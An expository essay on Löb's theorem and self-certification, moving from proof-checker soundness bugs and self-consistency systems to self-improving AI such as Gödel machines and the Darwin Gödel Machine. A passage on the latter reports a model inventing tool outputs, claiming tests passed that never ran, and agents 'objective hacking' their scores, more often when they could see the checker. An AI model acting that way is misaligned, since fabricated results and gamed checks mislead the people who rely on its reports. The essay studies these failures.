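According to *Coq Coq Correct!*, people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, although its theory is stable. The paper attributes the risk to unstated assumptions in the code, which later changes can easily break.

Lean 3's kernel never had a reported soundness bug. Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, which introduced bugs. Carneiro reports that work on Lean4Lean uncovered one, which has since been fixed. Between July and September 2026, the developers fixed at least five more flaws that let users prove a contradiction. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three that he had found with the company's internal models.

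One of Selsam's bugs came from a shortcut in which the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it also treated a and c as equal. But the kernel's equality test doesn't recognise every true equality, and a direct test of a and c might have failed. The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, a specially constructed input could exploit this to derive a contradiction.

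Another of his bugs was outside the kernel's code. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could push the counter past its maximum. The runtime then released memory that was still in use, which also led to a false proof. A correctness proof for the kernel's source code would not have covered this mistake, although the theorem about Milawa does cover Milawa's runtime.

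A second checker helps only to the extent that it does not share the first one's mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar found that Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain nested data types. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, Kumar built a proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these types is a port of the official code. As of 2024, Carneiro had written the checker for this part of Lean but little of the theory.

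In each case, the program accepted a statement that has no proof in its logic, so Acc(P) → □P was false. The September bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. That group includes readers of the Lean formalisation of program games, which was written mostly by AI agents.

Fully verifying the kernel and everything beneath it would eliminate such errors, but the limit set by Löb's theorem would remain, as it does for an error-free checker for PA.

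### Adding new proof methods

Users also want a checker to accept new kinds of steps. Suppose a proof needs an equation between two sums that contain the same thousand terms in different orders. Proving it from the basic laws of addition takes thousands of steps, but a program can quickly sort both lists of terms and compare them.

One solution is to have the program write out those thousands of steps. In the LCF approach, named after an Edinburgh proof assistant of the 1970s, only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". Other programs have to build theorems by calling it. A faulty method may then fail, or prove something other than what the user wanted, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel and its logic are sound. *HOL Light*, an overview of the system, credits this approach with letting users add inference rules without compromising soundness. The checker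 doesn't have to certify itself, because every use of the method produces an ordinary proof. The drawback is the time it takes to generate and check all the steps.

In *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers* (1979), Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz considered the alternative of letting users prove a new method correct once and then skip the steps. Let M be the program that compares sums.

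1. T proves that for every P, if M accepts P, then □P.
2. The user runs M on a particular equation P, and M accepts it. T can confirm this by calculation.
3. So T proves □P.
4. The checker adds P to its theorems.

The last step requires a reflection rule, which infers P from a proof of □P. Löb's theorem limits only the implication □P → P. The rule adds no new theorems to a sound T, such as PA, but it can make proofs much shorter.

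The rule requires more of T than consistency. PA + □⊥, which is PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is consistent but proves □P for every P, so with the reflection rule it would prove every sentence.

T also cannot prove that its rule is harmless, because it would have to prove □□P → □P for every P. When P is ⊥, this is □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, applied to □⊥, T proves this only if it proves □⊥, which a sound T does not. The designers therefore have to build in the rule from the start and justify it by reasoning from outside T.

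Milawa uses this kind of reflection throughout. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015), the journal version of Myreen and Davis's paper, describes the prover as a sequence of extensions of its kernel. Call the kernel A. Jared Davis used A to prove that if a more capable checker B accepts a formula, then A can also prove it. He then used B to verify a checker C in the same way, and so on up to a program that searches for proofs itself. None of these steps requires A to prove that its own theorems are true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from verifying its extensions. Anyone who trusts A can trust the final prover, but the reason to trust A has to come from elsewhere, such as the proof in HOL4.

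Coq and Lean users often take a middle course and prove a method correct without mentioning provability. For a method M that checks equations between two sums, the theorem would be "if M accepts an equation, the equation is true". Because M handles only this simple kind of equation, the theory T can define truth for that kind and prove the theorem by ordinary induction. The kernel then runs M as a calculation inside the proof.

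### Reflection in HOL

Just as PA+1 proves □P → P for proofs in PA, a strengthened HOL can prove it for proofs in HOL. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool for this in HOL4 and described it in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). For a given sentence φ, the tool produces the theorem "if φ has a proof in HOL, then φ", assuming that a certain large cardinal exists.

The large cardinal provides enough sets to construct a model of HOL inside HOL, much as Harrison's extra axiom did. Since HOL is sound for such models, any φ it proves is true in this one. To conclude φ itself, the tool also proves, for each φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. A statement about all sets of numbers, for instance, has to cover the same sets in both.

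The large-cardinal assumption is not part of the logic to which □ refers, so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem. But an agent that wanted to approve a successor that makes the same assumption would face the same difficulty as the agent at the dam. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the tool with an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to support what they called model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. It is related to the parametric polymorphism that let every agent at the dam use the same theory.

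## Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

None of the verified proof assistants proves its own full logic consistent without help from a stronger logic or an extra assumption. Yet some systems of arithmetic prove a sentence that expresses their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of ¬□⊥ in a consistent system with classical logic and a □ that meets the derivability conditions. Each of these systems must therefore lack one of those properties or express its consistency by something other than ¬□⊥.

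### Willard's arithmetics without multiplication

The simplest way to make a system prove its own consistency, proposed by Stephen Kleene, is to add an axiom stating that the system, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, as the discussion of Self-PA showed using the sentence A. The computer scientist Dan Willard found several arithmetics weak enough to stay consistent with such an axiom.

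Willard's systems can express that z is the product of x and y, but they do not prove that multiplication is a total function, meaning that every two numbers have a product. Many of them do prove that every two numbers have a sum.

This matters because multiplication produces huge numbers quickly. Starting from 2, thirty doublings give a number with 32 binary digits, while thirty squarings give one with more than a billion. With multiplication, but not with addition alone, a short proof can therefore establish the existence of numbers far larger than its own code number. Löb's argument requires numbers this large, because T has to prove that for every proof there is a longer one that verifies it.

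With further axioms, Willard's systems can still prove every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers pass a certain mechanical test", provided the test uses only functions whose values never exceed their inputs, such as subtraction and division. For example, if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, one of these systems can too.

In the systems with addition, the consistency axiom covers only proofs by semantic tableau. A tableau proof of P starts from ¬P and the axioms and breaks them into simpler sentences, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. An ordinary proof can establish a lemma P and then use P → Q to obtain Q, but a tableau has no such step. Every ordinary proof can be turned into a tableau, but the tableau may be so much longer that these systems cannot prove that it exists. They therefore prove that 0 = 1 has no tableau proof, but not that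 it has no ordinary proof. Those of Willard's systems that do prove this are weaker still, and do not even prove that every number has a successor.

The first derivability condition still holds for tableau proofs in the systems with addition, so the second or the third must fail. The second is the obvious candidate, because combining tableaux for P → Q and P into one for Q requires removing a lemma. Willard describes the result modestly. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) lists a paper of his on the "partial respects" in which a system with addition alone can verify its own consistency.

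According to Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), two of his tableau systems lose their exemption from Gödel's theorem if one adds the axiom that every two numbers have a product. That axiom is true, so these systems can prove their own consistency only by leaving out a truth. They remain exempt if one instead adds a generalised form of the floating-point multiplication that computers use. To multiply two floating-point numbers, each made up of leading digits and an exponent, a computer multiplies and rounds the digits and adds the exponents.

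The system's proof of its own consistency gives a user little assurance. The consistency statement is an axiom, so its proof is one line long, and an inconsistent system with such an axiom could prove its own consistency the same way. The reason to believe the statement is Willard's proof of it from outside the system.

### Rosser's cautious notion of proof

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first theorem by changing the meaning of "proof". A Rosser proof of P is an ordinary proof of P such that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P. PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof.

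Suppose the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 has code number 1,000, though a realistic number would be far larger. A larger number that coded a proof of 0 = 1 would not count as a Rosser proof, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before it. To prove in PA that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof, it is therefore enough to check the numbers up to 1,000, and a calculation shows that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes that if T is consistent, a sentence has a Rosser proof exactly when it has an ordinary one. But Rosser consistency means only that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before the first proof of 0 ≠ 1. An inconsistent system whose first proof of 0 = 1 came later, at code number 5,000, would also be Rosser consistent, and the same calculation would prove it. This is why few logicians count the result as knowledge of one's own consistency.

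Gödel's second theorem does not apply to Rosser's predicate because the predicate does not meet all the derivability conditions. If P → Q and P have Rosser proofs, joining them gives an ordinary proof of Q, but a proof of ¬Q might have come earlier. This never happens in a consistent system, but T would need to prove its own consistency to rule it out. There are many Rosser predicates because the order of the proofs depends on the coding. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that none of them meets both the second and third conditions. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), Toshiyasu Arai constructed one that meets the third, so Arai's predicate must violate the second.

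Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a cruder predicate of this kind, "x codes a provable sentence other than 0 = 1", which makes consistency trivially provable and resembles Kreisel's Bew\*. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen asked whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of provability or just one convenient way to formalise it. The second condition is hard to give up for anyone who wants to rely on a checker, because users constantly combine results that the checker has accepted separately.

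Neither tableau provability nor Rosser provability yields the general certificate. Montague's argument about knowledge applies to both because it needs only the first derivability condition. If □ stands for either one, let N be a sentence for which a consistent system T proves N ↔ ¬□N. Then T can prove the reflection instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but not □N → N.

Another option is to change the logic. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) presents a paracomplete arithmetic, in which "P or not P" does not hold for every P. In this system, a statement about all numbers is true if the system's own search for proofs certifies its general form, and false if the search refutes an instance. Montague's argument infers ¬□N from □N → ¬□N, and that step can fail in a logic of this kind. But according to *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), a survey of recent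 work, Ford derives the consistency sentence only after adding another rule of inference that makes the system strictly stronger.

### Consistency one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA, its logic and its ordinary notion of proof, but objects to using the sentence ¬□⊥ ("no number codes a proof of 0 = 1") to state consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), he returns to Hilbert's view that a consistency proof consists of an operation that shows that any given derivation contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. Consistency is then a series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

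Artemov argues that ¬□⊥ is stronger than this series, because PA's axioms do not single out the natural numbers. They also hold in nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large elements in addition to the natural numbers. In some of these models, an infinite element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". That element does not correspond to any finite derivation, but it makes ¬□⊥ false in the model.

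Write t : F for "t codes a proof of F in PA". A selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on consists of a computable function s, the selector, and a proof in PA of the sentence

for every x, s(x) : F(x)

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov about an easy case, the system that combines all the stages of a sequence like PA, PA+1, PA+2, where each stage adds the axiom that the one before is consistent. Any derivation d in the combined system uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage. The next stage has the axiom that this stage is consistent, which implies that d does not end in 0 = 1. The selector finds the stage and writes out this short argument.

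For PA itself, the selector has to do more work. Given a derivation d, it constructs a proof in PA as follows:

1. Find a number n that bounds the complexity of the formulas in d, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in them.
2. Write down a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas up to that complexity. By Tarski's theorem no formula does this for all of arithmetic, but PA has one for each n.
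3. Prove that the axioms in d satisfy Trₙ and that the rules of inference preserve this property. Every line of d therefore satisfies Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ.
5. Conclude that d does not end in 0 = 1.

The number s(d) codes the resulting proof. Each step is a routine calculation on code numbers, and PA can prove that the procedure works for every d. So PA proves "for every derivation, there is a proof in PA that it does not end in 0 = 1", but not "no derivation ends in 0 = 1".

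Artemov defends this as a proof of consistency on the grounds that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has the property. PA has no single sentence that covers all properties, so the textbook proof shows how to derive each instance from ordinary induction. Artemov argues that anyone who credits PA with proving complete induction should also credit it with proving its own consistency. However, a mathematician applies complete induction to one property at a time, whereas a certificate for a checker has to cover derivations that nobody has written yet.

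### A proof in hand and a proof somewhere

For each particular number t and sentence F, PA proves

t : F → F

This is the small reflection principle again. Artemov calls it explicit reflection and traces it to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. By contrast, □F → F, "if F has some proof, then F", doesn't specify a number for PA to check. This is why, by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □F → F only when it proves F.

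Explicit reflection turns a selector proof into ordinary proofs, one for each derivation. For a particular derivation d, PA proves that s(d) equals some number t and that t codes a proof of "d does not end in 0 = 1". Explicit reflection then yields a PA proof of the sentence itself. Selector proofs therefore add no theorems to PA.

Proving the general statement in PA would require the single sentence "for every x, if s(x) : F(x), then F(x)". Since s(x) is no longer a particular number, PA cannot prove this sentence by one calculation. When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", PA cannot prove it at all, because the sentence and the selector proof would together give ¬□⊥.

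Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, found another difference between explicit proofs and mere provability. Suppose PA proves that one selector always produces a proof that a second selector always produces a proof of F(x). Explicit reflection removes the inner layer, so nesting two selectors makes no more series provable than using one. Hirohiko Kushida showed that with □ in place of the selectors, additional layers make more series provable.

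### Has PA proved that it is consistent?

In his survey, Artemov answers yes and takes the result to refute the thesis that no system can formalise a proof of its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's second theorem as mathematics and objects only to interpreting ¬□⊥ as the statement that PA is consistent.

Gadsby's results make it possible to measure how much PA has proved. For any property F that a calculation can decide, the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a selector proof in PA exactly when PA proves

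if PA is consistent, then F holds of every number

For one direction, suppose PA proves this conditional, and take any number x. If F(x) is true, a calculation gives a proof of it. If F(x) is false, the conditional implies that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent PA proves everything, including F(x). Either way F(x) has a proof, and PA can carry out this argument for all x. For the other direction, if F(x) has a proof but is false, PA can also refute it by calculation, so PA is inconsistent.

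When F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", the conditional becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". So the mere existence of a selector proof for this series gives no information about whether PA is consistent.

Artemov describes a trivial selector that makes the same point. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that shows this. If so, it extends that proof with the line "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since everything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds. Artemov accepts it as a proof of the series but not as a proof of consistency, because if x did code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would use that proof to derive a false statement about x.

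Artemov's remedy is an informal test. A genuine consistency proof must first convince a mathematician as an ordinary argument, and its formal version then shows that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. The construction with Trₙ passes this test, and the trivial selector does not. Artemov answers the objection that a formal result should not depend on such a judgement by arguing that Gödel's interpreters also rely on one when they reject Rosser's consistency statement as contrived.

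Grobner replaces part of this judgement with a definition. His selector must extract the finite set of axioms that d uses, take a proof that this set is consistent, and infer that d does not end in 0 = 1. He shows that every extension of PA in the same language has such a selector if a machine can recognise its axioms, and he proves the same for ZF set theory and its extensions.

But Grobner's theorem does not require the system to be consistent, so it also covers PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. The simplest derivation of a contradiction there is the single line 0 = 1. The selector extracts this axiom, and the system proves that the axiom is consistent by itself, since it proves every sentence. The system therefore proves that the single line 0 = 1 does not end in 0 = 1, which is false, even though the selector meets the definition.

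Artemov answers such cases by saying that the informal argument breaks down for an inconsistent system. It does break down for PA + 0 = 1, because one of the axioms is plainly false. For PA, the argument convinces only someone who already accepts the axioms as true, and that person could conclude that PA is consistent without the selector. Artemov grants in his earlier paper that the value of the proof depends on "how much trust we invest into T itself".

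### The critics

Objections appeared soon after Artemov posted a first version in 2019. In *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) said he had not checked the construction but thought that results of this kind had long been known. He compared Artemov's claim to an argument by Detlefsen, based on Rosser predicates, that he had not found convincing. Another message to the list, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, calls Artemov's notion very weak and comparable to Rosser's.

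The comparison with Rosser is only partly fair. PA proves the Rosser consistency of every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a machine can recognise, because the proof needs only a finite check, but a selector proof in PA requires more. By Gadsby's equivalence, which he traces to Aleksandar Ignjatović, PA has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, so is W". This condition excludes many consistent systems.

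A critic in *serial discussion* objects that the step from "PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" to "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" requires reflection and so goes beyond PA. The objection holds when the step is made for all n at once. Explicit reflection answers it for each particular n, though PA can settle each such case by calculation, without a selector.

The same critic argues that PA with proofs of whole series is no longer standard PA, and that calling it PA is misleading. Artemov can reply that no new sentence becomes a theorem. But he changes what counts as PA proving something, and his conclusion that PA proves its own consistency depends on that change.

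### How far selectors reach

Selector proofs are also useful outside this dispute, for example with Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA cannot prove this, but it can prove that, for each starting number, there is a PA proof that the sequence reaches 0.

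| Statement about x | Does PA prove it for each particular x? | Does PA have a selector proof? | Does PA prove it for every x in one sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0 = x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Goodstein sequence from x reaches 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| x does not code a proof of □⊥ | Yes | No | No |

The first row differs from the next two in how many axioms the selector needs. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs its selector produces use axioms from the same finite part of PA. PA proves reflection for each finite part of itself, so it can turn a compact selector proof into a proof of the general sentence. Gadsby shows that the converse holds. Artemov's selector proof cannot be compact, because more complex derivations require induction for more complex formulas. He concludes that Gödel's second theorem forbids only compact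 proofs of PA's consistency.

Gadsby also characterizes selector provability using the ω-rule, which infers "F holds of every number" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Ordinals measure the height of these infinite proofs. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify such a proof of height below ε₀, the ordinal that Gentzen used. For the general sentence of a series with a selector proof, the height may also equal ε₀.

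The last row of the table is a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. They showed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + ¬□⊥, the system PA with its own consistency as an extra axiom. A contradiction in that system amounts to a proof of □⊥ in PA, so the selector would have to show of each derivation in PA that it does not end in □⊥. Suppose PA had such a selector proof. PA could then reason as follows:

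1. Assume □□⊥, so that some number x codes a proof of □⊥.
2. By calculation, PA proves that x codes a proof of □⊥.
3. By the selector, PA also proves that x does not code a proof of □⊥.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, which is □⊥.

This would be a proof in PA of □□⊥ → □⊥, the instance of reflection for □⊥, which Löb's theorem rules out.

Löb's theorem still holds, and it limits what selectors can do. Artemov's construction uses the ordinary □, which satisfies all three derivability conditions, so PA proves □P → P only when P is one of its theorems.

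## Self-improving programs and the claim that no AI can certify itself

A program that rewrites its own code could use proofs to ensure that each rewrite is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a design for such a program. More recent self-improving systems rely on tests instead, and it is less clear what Löb's theorem implies for them. Two papers from 2026 nevertheless use this theorem or related ones to argue that AI systems cannot fully verify themselves.

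### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine contains one program that interacts with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works in a formal system, A, whose axioms describe the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The utility function is usually the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The code can contain these axioms, including the description of itself, because a program can print its own text.

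The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof in A of a target theorem:

utility if the machine runs this rewrite at time t > utility if it goes on searching

The machine runs the rewrite as soon as it finds such a proof. The rewrite may replace almost all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Only six instructions can change the proof under construction, and none of them can insert an incorrect step.

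The option of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber infers that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, because the target theorem would be false if waiting were worth more. His proof assumes that A is consistent. Consistency is enough when A could refute a false comparison by calculation, but in general A has to be sound. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30, so the agent can prove that it should leave at once. If the shops had actually closed at 8, A could still be consistent, and the agent would have proved that a wasted trip was useful.

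### Where the machine has to trust its axioms

The machine does not have to prove A sound before it acts. Its code contains the rule "run the rewrite once you have a proof of the target theorem", and it can follow that rule without using any instance of □P → P. The proof itself may require one, depending on the rewrite.

Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from pressing a lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher. A can then prove directly what the new program will do. Since that program never acts on a proof, A's proof does not need to assume that A is sound.

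Now suppose the rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Schmidhuber expects this to be easy to justify, because the change costs almost nothing. But a faster searcher also acts sooner on whatever it proves, which is good only if the rewrites that it proves useful really are useful. Unless A can work out in advance which rewrites the searcher will find, it needs, for every rewrite r,

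□(r is useful) → r is useful

By Löb's theorem, A proves this only if it already proves that r is useful. The agent that had to approve its successor by proof met the same obstacle. Schmidhuber responds to the question of what prevents destructive later rewrites by saying that the machine makes its first rewrite only after proving it useful for all later ones. His reply does not explain how A could prove this.

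A limited lifespan partly avoids the problem. If the machine can never find a proof longer than N characters, it needs only the certificate for that limit, □_N P → P, which A can prove. But the proof of this certificate gets longer as N grows, and the machine has to find it within the same lifespan. The machine can also avoid the problem by never replacing its proof searcher, as in Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, but Schmidhuber says the resulting slowdown is typically far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

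The machine can also change its axioms. It may add theorems it has already derived, which shortens later proofs without making anything new provable. A step like the one from PA to PA+1 is harder to justify, because A cannot prove the new axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and comments that humans could not do much without a proof either. But humans can reason in a stronger theory than A, or try the change and see what happens.

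### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the idea of a program that edits its own code but replaced proofs with tests. The reason was practical and did not involve Löb's theorem. For most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove that the change will help. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

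The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
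4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and used models that have since been superseded. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

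Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first. A Gödel machine could have made them only after proving that they would raise it later.

The gains carried over to tests that were not used to select the agents. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. This is good evidence that the agents improved at programming in general, but it does not show whether they also improved in ways that neither benchmark measures.

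Another experiment shows how such tests can fail. In long sessions, the language model sometimes invented a tool call and its output, such as a report that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to fix this, scoring each agent from 0 to 2. Genuine tool calls left markers in the log, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a call. One agent scored a perfect 2.0. But a change that stopped the markers from being written would also pass this check, even if the model kept inventing results. Zhang and colleagues report a case of "objective hacking" in this experiment, in which an agent raised its score without solving the problem. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, so the researchers hid it.

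The agents do not certify themselves, since their scores come from benchmark tasks and they cannot edit the rules for choosing parents. Other systems are less restricted. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure defined on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure comes closer to the target theorem, which also takes later rewrites into account, but it is still a measurement rather than a proof.

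### Diminishing returns and unprovable sentences

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a sequence of AI systems, each of which can do everything the previous one could. Let U(n) be the probability that the nth system solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The main theorem is that the gain from one system to the next, U(n+1) − U(n), tends to zero, because U(n) never falls and cannot exceed 1. The proof uses no mathematical logic and would apply equally to a person working through a fixed set of puzzles. The theorem does not specify when the gains become small, and U(n) may still approach 1.

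In arguing for logical limits, Majumdar assumes that each system's reasoning forms a consistent theory Tₙ that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. A system solves a sentence if Tₙ proves or refutes it. By Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first theorem, Tₙ leaves some sentence undecided, and Majumdar concludes that the nth system cannot solve it. This conclusion also requires that the system can answer an arithmetical question only by a proof in Tₙ. Majumdar's argument uses only the converse, that the system solves whatever Tₙ decides. The undecided sentence may also differ for each n, and the next system may be able to decide it.

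The paper uses Löb's theorem only to show, correctly, that Tₙ cannot prove its own general reflection principle. This does not by itself yield an unsolved task in Majumdar's sense. PA + □⊥ refutes its own consistency, so by his definition it has solved the question of its own consistency, although its answer is wrong. Rosser's theorem, rather than Löb's, therefore guarantees an unsolved task.

### Safety as an undecidable property

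Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no program can certify the safety of a fully general AI. The argument relies mainly on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

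Suppose a verifier could decide whether any given program is safe. To find out whether a machine M halts on some input, we write a program that runs M on that input and then, if M halts, behaves safely. If M never halts, the program never produces any output, which we count as unsafe. We could therefore use the verifier to determine whether M halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

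Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that correctly judges every program. It still allows a proof that one particular program is safe, as well as a verifier that never approves an unsafe program but sometimes fails to approve a safe one. Gumbau Mezquita also considers finite hardware, where an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed system is safe but may take far too long, as it would for chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no program can determine this for every finite system.

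Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and certain other conditions hold, no program can decide in every case whether Φ leaves a program's safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when we know a system is safe, no algorithm can determine in advance whether its next version will be. If so, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate.

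This inference fails for the paper's own example. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ removes all its answers except the one for input 0. Φ therefore makes every safe program unsafe, and anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict that Φ will make it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

The claim is true for some other rules. Suppose the old version gives the number m for input 0. On input y, the new version runs machine number m for y steps. It answers 0 if that machine has not halted by then, and otherwise runs forever. A safe program then stays safe exactly when machine m never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every m. Some rules also keep every version safe while its behaviour continues to change. The agent at the dam could rewrite its flood forecasts any number of times, provided a fixed part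 of its code always prevented it from opening all the gates at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this kind of restriction as a way to avoid the problem, but regards it as a loss of generality.

The paper argues that having one AI supervise another only moves the problem up a level, because an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises. But a checker can be far simpler than the program whose proofs it checks, as the small kernels of proof assistants show. The paper itself lists attaching proofs to actions as a containment method, though this method would forbid safe actions whose proofs are too long.

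Its theorem about testing applies more directly to systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. The theorem covers any verifier that checks a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage and approves the program if it behaves correctly on them. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of faulty programs that it will approve, each behaving correctly on the inputs the verifier will check and incorrectly on all others. Passing every test therefore does not rule out failure, though the theorem does not show that any actual system fails in this way. It also does not apply to a verifier that reads the code, which can prove by induction that a program is correct for infinitely many inputs.

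| Conclusion | What it rests on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in solved tasks tend to zero (Majumdar) | Bounded increasing sequences converge | The tasks stay the same and no system loses an ability |
| Every system leaves some arithmetical sentence unsolved (Majumdar) | Rosser's theorem | The system answers such questions only by proof in a consistent theory |
| No system proves its own general reflection principle (Majumdar) | Löb's theorem | The same theory, with a standard □ |
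| No program decides the safety of every program (Gumbau Mezquita) | Rice's theorem | The verifier must always answer, and answer correctly |
| No program decides in every case whether a rewrite preserves safety status (Gumbau Mezquita) | Rice's theorem | The rewriting rule makes some safe program unsafe |
| Faulty programs can pass every test (Gumbau Mezquita) | The tests cover finitely many inputs | The verifier sees only behaviour on those inputs |

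### When Löb's theorem applies to an AI system

Löb's theorem rules out a system's certificate for itself if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do the system's conclusions form a definite theory that is closed under deduction?
2. Does the formula for "the system proves P" meet the three derivability conditions?
3. Is the certificate the general one, □P → P for every P, including sentences that the system has not proved?

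All three answers are yes for a proof-based agent that must approve whatever its successor may later prove, and for a Gödel machine that keeps a proof searcher and cannot predict what the searcher will find.

Suppose a language model grades exam answers, and let □P mean "the model marks P as correct". The model may accept both P and P → Q but reject Q, so its verdicts are not closed under deduction and □ violates the second derivability condition, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses. The model may also give P a different mark if asked again. We could add everything that follows from its verdicts, but if two of them contradicted each other, the resulting theory would contain every sentence. A school would also usually want a different certificate, for example that 98% of the marks are right.

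Löb's theorem therefore does not limit this grader, but that is no reason to think the grader is reliable. To find out how often it errs, the school must compare its marks with correct answers that the model has not seen. Other theorems may still apply. If the grader is a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same sentence, there is a sentence equivalent to "the grader does not mark this sentence as correct". The grader must either accept this sentence when it is false or fail to accept it when it is true. This argument uses none of the derivability conditions.

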